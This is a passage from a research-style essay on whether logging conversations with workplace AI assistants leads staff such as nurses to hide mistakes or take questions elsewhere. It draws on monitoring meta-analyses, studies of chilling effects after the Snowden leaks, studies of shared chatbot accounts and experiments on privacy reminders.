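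The entries for Google and xAI come from general rules on sharing data, which don't name the police as a recipient. OpenAI's entry is the narrowest, though its privacy policy also contains a broader clause about sharing data with governments. No company explains how its broad and narrow provisions interact, so Cheon and colleagues had to decide which of the two documents took priority. No company states exactly which facts lead to a referral, or whether it tells the user afterwards.

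Companies wrote these policies with violence in mind, so a nurse who admits to giving a dose late has little to fear from them. Questions that look sinister out of context are more difficult. Nurses have good reasons to ask how much potassium would stop a patient's heart, but the same question from a stranger on a consumer chatbot might worry a reviewer. OpenAI's notice allows it to refer a conversation even if the user has not stated a target, means or time. A nurse who had read about the Florida arrest might prefer not to ask, although a reviewer who saw the rest of the conversation would probably understand why the nurse had asked.

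### Real use or believed use?

*Gross negligence*, the government-commissioned review that Sir Norman Williams led in 2018, heard from doctors who feared that the General Medical Council (GMC) would use its legal powers to make them hand over incriminating written reflections. Nobody gave the review an example of this, and there was no suggestion that the GMC had ever done so. The panel nevertheless concluded that misunderstanding of the power had made doctors less willing to reflect.

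In more than a decade of advising doctors, Bradshaw had known reflections to cause trouble only when they were inadequate, and they had often helped to end disciplinary action. Her employer defends doctors and wants them to keep reflecting, but she has also seen far more such cases than the average GP. On her account, doctors who stopped recording their mistakes to protect themselves may have increased their risk.

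Some doctors and students remained afraid after the facts were corrected. On 1 February 2018, Bradshaw's organisation announced in *E-portfolios and the Dr Bawa-Garba case* (Bradshaw, 2018) that the portfolio had played no part in the trial. Ten weeks later, half of Pulse's respondents said they had stopped or adapted their reflections. Some may not have heard the correction, but others had and were still worried. One trainee GP told Pulse that there had been some misunderstanding about the reflections, but he still thought it wise to write less. Chloe Webster, a medical student, also knew that the portfolio had not been put in evidence, but she concluded in *Is reflective practice safe?* (Webster, 2018) that "I don't think we are safe at all".

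The doctors had reason to be wary. Prosecutors told the Williams panel that they were unlikely to use reflective material in a manslaughter case but that they could, and the panel rejected giving it legal privilege. The GMC states in *Disclosure of reflective notes* that it does not ask for reflections when it investigates a doctor, but it can't promise that the courts won't. A doctor who writes an honest account of a fatal error therefore runs a small risk of a ruinous outcome, and being told that this has hardly ever happened does not remove that risk.

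The fear is therefore better explained by people's belief that the record may be used against them than by its actual use, as long as "belief" includes accurate beliefs about what others are allowed to do. Actual use still matters because one famous case can persuade thousands of people who will never face a prosecutor, though a case can have this effect even if the record wasn't used in it. The Williams panel seems to have understood this when it recommended removing regulators' power to demand reflections, which regulators said they would not use anyway.

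People fear some detailed records more than others. After police searched a children's emergency centre in South Korea on 30 September 2026, the country's paediatric emergency doctors protested that the search was unnecessary. *Police search and seizure during ongoing care in a pediatric emergency center* (Huh, 2026) reproduces their statement. They pointed out that electronic medical records already keep permanent logs of who created, changed or opened an entry, often to the second, and that investigators could ordinarily get what they needed through routine requests. The doctors treated the log as something that could spare them a police raid, perhaps because it recorded their work without requiring them to write down their mistakes.

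As long as his manager is allowed to open the assistant's log, the nurse may reasonably wonder whether it will be used to discipline him, even if the hospital truthfully tells him that nobody has ever been disciplined because of it.

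## Does being monitored at work make people hide errors?

A nurse who worries about who can read the log may still report as many mistakes as before. Research on electronic monitoring is the obvious source of evidence on how people behave when watched. Electronic monitoring is the use of technology to observe, record and analyse how employees work. Since the 1980s, psychologists have compared monitored workers with unmonitored ones and learned a fair amount about stress, attitudes and output, but they have rarely counted the mistakes that workers admit.

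### Slightly more stress and no better work

In 2022, management researcher Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples covering 23,461 people, including call centre staff, office workers and police on patrol. According to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, they found no correlation between monitoring and performance, but every type of monitoring tended to increase stress. An earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), covered 73 samples and 17,512 people and gives detailed figures.

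*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, mostly from the United States. The table shows the correlation between monitoring and each outcome in the two analyses, with 95% intervals. The analyses probably share many studies, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version | Siegel and colleagues, 2022 |
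|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Sense that privacy has been invaded | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) | Not analysed |
| Misbehaviour at work | Not analysed | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

These effects are small. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker had about a 61% chance of being more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one. The chance would be about 56% with a correlation of 0.11, and 50% with no effect.

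Monitoring may affect stress more in real jobs than in laboratories. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress in field studies and none in laboratory studies. The difference is plausible, since a student monitored for an hour in an experiment has no job to lose. But employers who monitor heavily may also run stressful workplaces in other ways, and most field studies can't separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of those other conditions.

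A small average could also hide larger effects that cancel out, as König (2024) suggests in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, a review that reaches much the same conclusions about stress and performance. With an AI log, one nurse might check every dose twice because the hospital can see his overrides, while another might stop asking the assistant questions. The hospital would gain from the first change and lose from the second, but the average would barely move.

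Some effects may also fade. König told Scientific American that monitored workers may briefly do better, then return to their normal routines. If nurses got used to an AI log in the same way, a drop in reporting during its first month might not last. But they could become guarded again as soon as a manager used the log against someone.

### Monitoring people to help them or to judge them

Ravid and colleagues sorted studies by the reason people were given for the monitoring. Employers who monitor for performance hold workers to account by comparing them with each other or with a standard, often with rewards and punishments. Those who monitor for development give workers feedback to help them improve, usually without tying the results to pay or discipline. Employers may also monitor staff for safety or legal records, as with police body cameras, or give no reason.

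| Reason given | Correlation with attitudes to work | Correlation with stress |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.03) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.22) |
| Development | 0.20 (−0.26 to 0.61) | No studies |
| Safety or legal records | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.10) | 0.16 (−0.04 to 0.37) |
| None | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.05) | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.30) |

An AI oversight log counts as safety monitoring if the hospital uses it only for safety. Attitudes were significantly better under safety monitoring than under performance monitoring, but the safety figure comes from only three samples. The figure for development monitoring also comes from three samples, and its interval is too wide to show whether such monitoring improves attitudes. The performance category includes monitoring for bonuses, so it doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring for discipline.

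Feedback alone doesn't make monitoring feel helpful. Siegel and colleagues had too few studies to test whether monitoring for workers' development causes less stress, but they could compare systems with and without feedback. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 with feedback and −0.02 without it. A nurse may not feel supported by feedback that he has overridden more warnings than anyone else on the ward.

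The purpose of monitoring does affect how people respond when they imagine being monitored. In *Does Electronic Monitoring Pay Off?*, Siegel, König and Porsch asked people to imagine applying for a job and described the future workplace to them. Monitoring meant to control staff raised more privacy concerns and made the employer less attractive than monitoring meant to support them.

Siegel, König and Jörg's *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* surveyed people already in such jobs, with less encouraging results. The 391 industrial workers, at 29 organisations in Germany, ticked which of 15 kinds of monitoring their employer used and rated whether it was meant to help or to control them. Workers at organisations with more monitoring were more stressed, and seeing its purpose as helpful did not clearly weaken that link. Where workers saw the purpose as more helpful, more monitoring went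 with lower job satisfaction, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Workers who thought monitoring was meant to control them reported more stress than others in the same organisation, with a correlation of 0.40. But stressed workers may be more likely to see monitoring as control, and 29 organisations are too few to establish how the purpose of monitoring changes its effects. German employees also have strong legal protection, so the employer's stated purpose may matter less to them than to workers elsewhere.

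An employer's explanation can change how workers respond, even when monitoring is relaxed. Scientific American describes a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, a website for freelancers. When top performers were allowed to turn off the monitoring software without being told why, their productivity fell by nearly 20%. It did not fall among those who were told they had earned this through their impressive output.

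People's reactions to monitoring also depend on who can read the data, at least in imagined workplaces. *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), from the German university FAU, reports an experiment in which Wolff, Niessen and colleagues gave 886 people descriptions of monitoring systems. When managers had access to the data, people found the system more invasive, were more anxious about being evaluated and were less willing to accept it. This supports the prediction from Edmondson's work on psychological safety that it matters who people expect to see the data. But the participants had no mistakes to report, so the experiment is evidence of anxiety and did not test whether people would hide errors.

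Ravid and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes where employers were more open about monitoring (correlation of 0.24) and where workers had more control over it (also 0.24). More invasive monitoring, which covers more of what people do or gives them less control, was associated with worse attitudes (−0.17) and worse performance (−0.22), although the performance figure comes from only six samples. They had too few studies to test whether openness reduces stress, and none of these results show whether a transparency notice changes what people report.

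A hospital can't give nurses full control over an oversight log, because a nurse who could pause it might do so just before the events investigators most need to understand. But it could let nurses comment on entries without being able to delete them.

### Factory workers who hid what they were doing

Bernstein came closer to observing concealment itself in *The Transparency Paradox* (2012). He studied a plant in southern China where 14,000 people made mobile phones. Managers could see across factory floors as long as football fields, workers' hats showed their roles, and screens and whiteboards displayed each line's output.

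Bernstein suspected that workers would behave differently in front of him, so he placed three Chinese-born students on the production lines as ordinary recruits. Only three senior people at the plant knew who they were. During breaks the students recorded what they had seen, and over the first visit they gathered about 800 hours of observation. Bernstein then ran a five-month field experiment in which some lines worked out of managers' view.

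The hidden lines performed significantly better, and the improvement lasted. Workers in full view had concealed what they were doing, some of it useful, through "codes and other costly means". Privacy let them experiment, avoid distractions and depart from the official method when they knew a better one. Managers had made the whole factory floor visible so that they could learn from it, but this gave workers a reason to hide some of the practices most worth learning from.

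Researchers and workers had described such behaviour in factories long before. In one company, managers ordered to make surprise inspections phoned ahead with the time and route. A former General Motors worker described how he and his colleagues hid their informal job-sharing. As Bernstein summarises it, the easier it was to observe the floor, the more effort workers wasted on hiding.

Something similar could happen on the nurse's ward. Suppose the nurses know that the assistant often uses outdated patient weights, so they weigh patients themselves and dismiss its warnings. If the hospital counts dismissed warnings as violations, the nurses might appear to follow the warnings while quietly working around them. The log would show fewer violations, and the hospital would lose its chance to discover that the weights were wrong.

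However, Bernstein measured output, not how many errors workers disclosed. His workers were also hiding from managers watching in person, which is easier than hiding from software that records every click. And because he gave privacy to whole lines, workers on the same line could still see one another. His experiment is a reason to worry about managers watching a team, but it doesn't show that people would hide errors from a safety analyst in another building.

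People can mislead software in other ways. Ravid told Scientific American about employees who tap the keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch. A nurse who knows that the software times his overrides could wait 20 seconds before dismissing a warning he has already judged wrong. Anyone studying the log would think he had considered the warning carefully.

Monitoring can also improve the behaviour it measures while something else gets worse. A 2020 study cited in the same article found that electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their daily limit on driving hours but more likely to crash. Drivers short of time may have hurried, though the article doesn't establish the reason.

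Some monitored workers break more rules. Siegel and colleagues found a small correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and misbehaviour across 11 samples with 2,815 people. The misbehaviour included cyberloafing (using the internet for private purposes during work) and the workplace deviance that Thiel and colleagues measured in a 2021 study. One explanation is that employees take monitoring as a sign of distrust and treat the employer worse in return.

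That result is weak evidence about whether monitoring makes people hide errors. All but one of the samples came from field studies, so employers may have introduced monitoring because staff were already misbehaving. The researchers also relied on workers' or colleagues' accounts of the misbehaviour, and workers who felt watched may have admitted less of it. Someone who takes long lunch breaks to get back at their employer might still report a wrong dose, because the patient didn't introduce the monitoring.

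### When an AI does the monitoring

Those studies mostly concern ordinary software and human managers. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek ran four experiments with nearly 1,200 participants to test whether people react differently to monitoring by AI. Dean (2024) summarises the experiments for Cornell University in *More complaints, worse performance when AI monitors employees*.

In the first study, people recalled a time when either a person or an algorithm had monitored them. Those who recalled an algorithm reported feeling less autonomy and were more likely to say they had resisted. People may have remembered different kinds of jobs, though, so this comparison can't show that the algorithm was the cause.

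In the next two experiments, participants all did the same task, inventing ideas for a theme park, while a research assistant or a supposed AI monitored their work. After several minutes, the monitor told them they weren't producing enough ideas and should try harder. In one of the experiments, more than 30% of participants criticised the AI's monitoring, compared with about 7% who criticised the human's. Those who thought an AI was monitoring them also came up with fewer ideas.

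This is relevant to reporting because participants contributed less when they thought an AI was watching than when they thought a person was, even though both groups got the same message. But they were thinking of ideas for a theme park, so they weren't hiding mistakes, and a dull idea wouldn't put their jobs at risk. The monitor had also just criticised them, which an AI log that silently records a nurse's questions wouldn't do. And the study compared an AI observer with a human one, so it can't show whether people would have had more ideas with nobody watching.

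In the fourth experiment, participants imagined working in a call centre where a person or an AI would analyse some of their calls. Some were told the analysis was for evaluation, and others that it was for developmental feedback. When the purpose was development, AI monitoring no longer made people feel less autonomous than human monitoring did, or more likely to say they would quit. As with the other scenario studies, the German factory survey is a reason to doubt that stating a purpose works so well in real jobs.

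The most recent experiment is about safety monitoring, which is closer to an oversight log. Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, asked a nationally representative sample of 2,172 Dutch adults to judge a workplace that was introducing a new safety system. Each person read one of three versions, which differed only in whether human supervisors, AI alone, or both together did the monitoring.

| Expected quality of the job, compared with human supervision | AI alone | AI with human supervisors |
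|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Meaningfulness of the work | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Value of the job to society | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The figures are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers varied. A difference of 0.15 is small. If two people each judged a different workplace, the one who read about human supervision would give the higher satisfaction rating about 54% of the time.

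People thought the AI systems would be as effective as human supervisors, so expecting more accidents doesn't explain why they rated the job lower. They also thought AI would show less respect for workers' privacy and dignity. Nikolova had expected a human supervisor to soften the effect, because workers could still talk to someone responsible for interpreting the AI's warnings, but having one made almost no difference.

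Nurses therefore may not accept an AI log just because a person reviews it. In Wolff and Niessen's experiment, giving managers access made people more anxious, so adding a human reader might replace one worry with another. However, both experiments asked people what they would feel and did not measure what they would report.

### Records that leave out the reason

One explanation for this resistance is that people expect to be judged on a record that leaves out their reasons, before they can explain them. Zitek told Dean that the trouble starts when people feel that an evaluation is "happening automatically, straight from the data" and they can't put it in context. Ravid argued in Scientific American in 2026 that managers still need "human insight and conversations" to understand what advanced monitoring technology records.

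A US postal worker quoted in the same article complained that managers questioned staff for needing the toilet or checking a package twice. Both look like delays in a scanner's data. The nurse's four-second override could be misread in the same way.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Schlund and Zitek didn't compare people who could explain their data with people who couldn't. In the call centre scenario, the gap between AI and human monitoring disappeared when the purpose changed to development, even though nobody had promised to consider context. Perhaps people worry less about missing context when no one will judge them. Nikolova's result also counts somewhat against the explanation, because a human supervisor should be able to supply the context an AI misses, but adding one barely helped. Her respondents may have doubted that the supervisor would listen.

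If loss of context is the main problem, people may still report their errors. A nurse who expects someone to misread his override has a reason to report it himself and explain that the patient's recorded weight was out of date. He is more likely to keep quiet if he thinks that explaining will draw attention to an entry nobody would otherwise open, or that the reader has already made up their mind.

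To test whether nurses report fewer errors because they fear being misread, a hospital could let those on some wards attach a short explanation to any log entry. If that fear is the cause, reports should recover on those wards. If nurses instead fear punishment for real mistakes, the option would help little, because an accurate explanation could make matters worse for them. Explanations would have to be optional, because nurses who had to explain every override would soon type the same few words each time.

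### The missing count of error reports

None of these studies counted how many errors people reported or how often they asked for help. The closest category in Ravid and colleagues' analysis is "contextual performance", which broadly means useful things people do beyond their assigned tasks, and might include reporting a hazard that nobody asked about. The correlation between contextual performance and monitoring was −0.01. With more invasive monitoring it was −0.19, but the interval ran from −0.51 to 0.13, so even the direction is uncertain. The researchers listed the effect of safety monitoring on safety behaviour as a question still to be studied.

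Siegel and colleagues cite Tamuz's 1987 work on computer surveillance and air safety reporting as an early part of the debate, but reporting wasn't one of the four outcomes they examined. The aviation research therefore addresses the question more directly than most of the later experiments, though it lacks their controlled comparisons.

The stress figures can't stand in for the missing counts. Suppose that monitoring reduced reporting only by making people more stressed, and that stress had a correlation of −0.30 with reporting, a figure chosen for illustration. The correlation between monitoring and reporting would then be the product of the two:

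0.19 × (−0.30) ≈ −0.06

If 31% of a hospital's nurses reported their near misses, as among the Chinese operating-room nurses, and the hospital monitored half of its nurses, this would amount to a gap of about five percentage points between monitored and unmonitored nurses, which the hospital might not notice.

Logging could still suppress far more reports than that, but general stress would probably not be the reason. Nurses would have to fear what a particular reader might do with a particular admission, and a questionnaire about their usual stress would not measure that fear.

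Researchers could measure the effect of this fear with a small change to the existing experiments. They could give people a task with an AI assistant that makes a few planted errors, and ask them to report whatever went wrong, including their own mistakes. They would tell some participants that only a safety team could read the log, and others that the person deciding their bonus could read it too. The researchers would know about every planted error and have a recording of the rest, so they could count how many each group left unreported.

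## Do people hold back from an AI when they know it keeps a record?

People in monitoring experiments have rarely had a mistake to confess, so researchers couldn't count what they withheld. A similar kind of holding back is easier to count on websites, because they record how often people look things up. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). They revealed that the agency was monitoring phone records, emails, online chats and browsing histories. If the news frightened people away from certain subjects, the number of lookups on those subjects should have fallen afterwards.

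### After the Snowden leaks

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney counted visits to Wikipedia articles that might look suspicious to a government. Penney chose the topics from a list of terrorism keywords used by the US Department of Homeland Security. The 48 articles included "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", according to The Washington Times (2016). Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so anyone who stopped out of fear of surveillance gave up something harmless.

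Penney used an interrupted time series. This design uses the months before an event to estimate what would have happened without it, then checks for a break when the event occurs. The data covered 32 months, from January 2012 to August 2014.

Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that average monthly views of the articles fell by 526,614, or about 19.5%, after June 2013. That implies a fall from roughly 2.7 million views a month to 2.2 million. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, reports a drop of nearly 30%. The 19.5% compares the average month before the leaks with the average month after them, and a sudden break in the trend can be larger or smaller. Citizen Lab adds that traffic fell even further for the topics survey respondents considered most sensitive.

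An earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a much smaller effect on Google searches. They compared searches before and after June 2013 for words that might interest the government or embarrass the searcher. Searches for certain privacy-sensitive terms fell by 5%. In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), they later observed that digital surveillance is easier to study with data than informants and undercover police were.

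StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, described a small but definite change in searches for forbidden words in the United States and none in other countries, while searches in general were still increasing. The post called it "a wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for those words.

Neither study can prove that fear caused the drop, because nobody could randomly choose who heard about the NSA's surveillance. Interest in terrorism also follows the news, so the Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the leaks, could have raised the earlier Wikipedia figures. Penney points out that Marthews and Tucker had no true control group and that Google supplied only adjusted figures, on a scale from 0 to 100. People may also have made the same searches on another search engine.

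It's also unclear how long such effects last. The Google data stopped in December 2013. Penney's ran eight months longer, and the lower average suggests more than a brief scare. But Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, and found that people changed their behaviour immediately after the leaks but that the change "faded quickly". Penney also cites a 2013 experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert in which the risk of embarrassing publicity had little effect on how people behaved, although the participants had some choice about whether to take that risk.

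Asking an AI assistant how fast a potassium drip may run is much like searching the web, so these studies are a reason to expect a nurse to ask somewhat fewer questions once he knows about the log, especially on subjects he finds embarrassing. They are weaker evidence about whether he would admit mistakes, because reading about car bombs isn't a confession. He also has a different observer to worry about. His hospital knows his name and decides whether to promote him, whereas the NSA was unlikely ever to contact an ordinary Wikipedia reader.

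Penney cites a survey in which 87% of American adults had heard at least something about the surveillance Snowden revealed. A hospital's log may be much less well known among its nurses.

### When colleagues can read the chat

The best evidence on AI users comes from people who share one subscription and can open each other's conversations. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 such people in South Korea and interviewed 36. Most shared with family or friends, but 23% shared with coworkers, and some used an account their company paid for.

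Interviewees held back by leaving out sensitive details, avoiding some subjects or choosing more polite wording. They also deleted or edited conversations afterwards. Some used temporary chats, which aren't saved to the history, or opened a free account of their own for private questions.

One of them led a team at work and shared a ChatGPT account with several other people. She deleted everything, partly because a colleague who saw her questions might think "she doesn't even know this". She rarely used the shared account for anything personal and relied mainly on a free one. Her position is close to the nurse's. Nobody had threatened to discipline her, but she didn't want her colleagues to see what she had needed to ask.

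Her caution was reasonable, since 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted looking at other people's chats, often after agreeing not to. One man had asked the AI to take his side in an argument with his girlfriend, who read the conversation and challenged him about it.

Other people were happy to have readers. One participant hoped their chats would be a good influence on anyone who read them. Another learned from a co-user to ask for a text to be cut by 30% instead of just "shortened". But an audience can distort a record even when it doesn't silence anyone. The team leader who deleted her chats also polished her English practice because others might see it. If nurses worded their questions to look competent, even a log with plenty of text would mislead anyone trying to find out what the nurses didn't understand.

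Who the readers were also mattered. Two interviewees preferred to share with people they didn't know well, and one turned down an offer from close friends because sharing with them would feel more self-conscious. For the same reason, a nurse might worry less about a safety analyst in another building than about the colleagues he works with every night.

Song and colleagues did not count how many interviewees censored themselves or how many questions went unasked. They recruited survey participants through personal contacts, social media and university communities, so the sample doesn't represent Korean users in general, let alone employees elsewhere. Most of their examples concern private matters such as fortune-telling and personal worries. Little other research fills these gaps. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of AI assistants that come to involve several people in *When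 Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, but their only source on users who delete chats or switch to private accounts is Song and colleagues' study.

### Seven months of logged speech

Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who cannot speak easily because of a neuromotor disease, types what he wants to say on his phone and shows people the screen. From November 2024 to May 2025 he used an app that stored every message but made no suggestions. In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) later used the messages to train an AI to suggest phrases in his style.

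Within two weeks he noticed that he was swearing less, making fewer dark jokes and no longer gossiping with the doorman. He described this as automatic, like watching your language in front of children. Once, when he wanted to complain to a friend about a neighbour, he went back to his phone's ordinary notes app so there would be no record of what he said.

Weinberg writes that he felt exposed even though others couldn't see the data. He had helped design the system and knew what it was for, and he was not worried about a boss. He was reluctant partly because he didn't want the AI to learn certain expressions, but he also disliked having casual remarks preserved. If that reaction is common, nurses may type less freely even when a hospital strictly limits who can read its log.

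But this is one person's diary, and he was studying his own reaction to being logged, which must have made him more aware of it. He also held back less than the diary might suggest. The app collected 19,764 messages, and an automatic filter later removed 269 of them as potentially offensive, so he had evidently not stopped swearing. The log also covered his whole social life, including conversations in bars, and a nurse might find it much easier to accept a record that covers only work.

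### People who tell chatbots a great deal

Other users seem to forget about the record, or accept it. In the summer of 2025, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had felt that a chatbot responded with empathy. Almost all said they shared more when this happened, some of them about grief and trauma. Most (12 to 15 of the 21, as the researchers use the word) did nothing to protect their privacy in these conversations.

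One participant named privacy as his biggest worry and asked who sees what people type, yet he had told ChatGPT about a hard day at work and a very difficult client. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and likewise reported a "stark disconnect between user concerns and behavior".

Some people find it easier to confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person. One interviewee said he might share more with ChatGPT than with another human, because he wouldn't feel embarrassed in front of a computer program. A nurse might therefore tell an AI assistant about mistakes he would never mention to his manager. But this depends on his thinking of the assistant as his only audience. If he remembers that the hospital can read the conversation, he may feel embarrassed again.

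Cao and colleagues chose people who were likely to have confided in a chatbot, so their figures don't measure how common this is. The interviewees had mostly used consumer products to talk about their private lives, and none of the examples involved an employer who could read the chat. The study is good evidence that people can worry about a record and still reveal a lot, but it doesn't establish whether they would do the same at work.

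In *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 224 Europeans who used ChatGPT in their jobs. They measured how often people used it and for how many kinds of task, but not what people typed. People who worried more about online privacy tended to use ChatGPT less, but the correlation was only −0.14, so differences in concern accounted for about 2% of the differences in how often people used it.

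The link was stronger (−0.23) among the 121 people whose employers had no AI policy, or none they knew of. Nirschl and colleagues found no significant link among the 103 with a policy. Clear rules may reassure people, but finding a significant link in only one group doesn't prove that the two groups differ. The rules were mostly about protecting confidential information, such as by removing names before pasting in a document, so they gave employees no assurance about who would read their chats.

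The survey may underestimate how many people hold back. Everyone in it used ChatGPT, so it missed people who avoided ChatGPT altogether because of privacy worries. The researchers also collected the answers, apparently in early 2024, when OpenAI's business plans were only weeks or months old, and did not record who used them. Many participants may have been using accounts that their employers couldn't open.

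They also answered only 36% of the questions about ChatGPT's data practices correctly on average, and 90% wrongly believed that the privacy policy guaranteed anonymity for their personal information. People who believe this may disclose freely because they feel safe, so their openness doesn't show how they would behave if they knew that a log carried their names.

### Questions that move to another tool

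A nurse who doesn't want a question on file can still ask it somewhere else. Weinberg did this when he switched to his notes app, and so did the Korean team leader with her free account. With this kind of displacement, the nurse still gets an answer, perhaps even a good one, but the hospital doesn't see the question or any mistake that follows from it.

When people take questions to another tool, they can distort the log far out of proportion to the number of questions they move, because they are most likely to move the ones that would embarrass them. Suppose nurses on a ward ask the assistant 1,000 questions a month. Of these, 900 are routine, and 1% of the routine questions reveal a mistake by the nurse or the assistant. The other 100 are awkward, and 20% of those reveal a mistake. The nurses then learn about the log and take half of their awkward questions to a chatbot on their own phones.

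| In the hospital's log | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 900 | 900 |
| Awkward questions | 100 | 50 |
| Mistakes revealed by routine questions | 9 | 9 |
| Mistakes revealed by awkward questions | 20 | 10 |
| All mistakes revealed | 29 | 19 |

The number of questions has fallen by 5%, as in the Google study, and the hospital might not notice. But the number of logged mistakes has fallen by about a third. A manager could easily conclude that the ward has become safer when the nurses are making as many mistakes as before, or possibly more, since a consumer chatbot doesn't know the hospital's own rules for potassium.

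The figures are invented, and no study in this field has compared an employer's log with what the same employees typed into their own accounts. This would be difficult because people who hide their chatbot use from an employer have good reason to hide it from the employer's researchers too. A hospital could at least check whether visits to consumer chatbots on its network increased after it announced the log, although this check would miss a nurse using his own mobile connection.

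Fear of a log is only one reason to use another tool. The Korean team leader disliked leaving logs, but she also worried about what other people would think of her. Some employers have banned ChatGPT, as Samsung and JPMorgan did for a time. Nirschl and colleagues expect employees to get around such bans by using other chatbots that nobody has checked, though they did not test this. Other employees use their own accounts because they are more convenient or work better. A nurse who had been using his phone since before the hospital bought its assistant, for example, would not have started because of the assistant's log.

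A nurse's reason for using his phone affects what would bring him back to the logged assistant:

| Why he uses a chatbot on his own phone | What should change his mind |
|---|---|
| He fears that the log will be used against him | Convincing limits on who can read it and what they can do with it |
| He doesn't want colleagues to think he can't do his job | Colleagues who openly use the assistant for basic questions |
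| The hospital bans AI or offers no assistant | An approved assistant, even one that keeps a log |

If a hospital misjudges why people hold back, it could spend months negotiating access to the log without getting them to ask more questions. Several motives can also apply to the same person. Any record is more dangerous to a user who is breaking a ban, because it proves the violation as well as the mistake they were asking about.

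## Does telling people about the logging help or hurt?

Hiding the assistant's log from nurses would be unfair, and in many places illegal, even though it would be the simplest way to stop them avoiding the assistant for fear of being recorded. A nurse who typed that he had given a dose two hours late would be supplying evidence against himself without knowing it.

The logging probably wouldn't stay secret either. Once a manager quoted a nurse's question back to him in a disciplinary meeting, the whole ward would hear about it, and the other nurses would learn about the log from its most frightening use.

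Telling nurses about the logging also has a drawback, because a notice may remind them to watch what they type. A transparency notice tells users what the system records, why, for how long and who can read it. Even a very short one reveals that a record exists. A fuller one may also promise limits on how people use the record, or give users some control over it. Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes among workers whose employers were more open about monitoring, but that doesn't show that those workers admitted more errors. Most experiments that counted admissions come from survey research, and in them reminders, promises and control had different effects.

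### Reminders about privacy

In one experiment in *Strangers on a Plane*, John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) asked 200 students on the Carnegie Mellon campus 15 questions about embarrassing or illegal behaviour, such as whether they had ever driven drunk or tried to peek at someone else's email. Some students saw the questions on a website called "How BAD Are U???" with a cartoon devil, some saw them under the university's crest and a formal title, and others saw them on a plain page. Students answered yes to 28% of the questions on the devil site, 21% on the plain one and 17% on the official one.

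People confessed most on the devil site, even though a separate group of students had rated it much less secure than the official one. The official and plain sites did not differ significantly in how much people confessed, so the casual look seems to have encouraged confession more than the crest discouraged it.

People also admitted more when the admission was a by-product of something else. Among 890 visitors to the New York Times website, those asked directly admitted to 19% of the more intrusive behaviours. Others rated how unethical each behaviour was, using one scale if they had ever done it and another if they hadn't, and they admitted to 24%. Many admissions in an AI log would also be by-products, because a nurse who asks what to watch for after a late dose is thinking about the patient, not about confessing.

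Another of the experiments comes closer to testing a notice. Before the survey, some participants sorted emails into ordinary spam and phishing emails, which try to steal passwords. The others looked at photos of fish and guessed which species were endangered. After the fish task, people admitted to 33% of the behaviours on the casual site and 29% on the official one. After the phishing task, which was meant to make people think about privacy, the gap disappeared.

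But the privacy reminder had no significant effect on admissions across the two sites combined. John and colleagues infer that showing people a privacy policy may backfire by making them worry. This is plausible, but none of their experiments showed anyone a privacy policy. The result gives hospitals a narrower reason for concern, which is that if an assistant has a friendly name and a chatty manner, a notice might prevent the extra admissions nurses make when they forget who else can read them.

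A reminder may have more effect if it appears just as someone is about to press send. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students do office-type tasks with an imitation of ChatGPT. In the first session, eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy. In the second, a panel opened whenever they tried to send details such as names or social security numbers, with an option to disguise them. Nine students tried to send such details, and eight then disguised at least some of them. Four also began to remove details before the panel opened.

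Ten students are far too few to estimate how often people would react this way. The panel session always came second, so practice may explain part of the change. The panel also made details easy to hide, so the warning may not explain the rest. And the students were protecting identifying details in invented documents, not concealing mistakes. Still, several were apparently willing to protect the data but hadn't thought of it until the panel appeared. If nurses are the same, a notice they read once on their first day will affect them less than one they see with every question.

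### Promises of confidentiality

One of the ten students stopped using the panel's disguises after he opted out of letting the company train its AI on his conversations and switched off the chatbot's memory. He trusted the company to keep its promise. Another student also opted out but doubted this would protect her.

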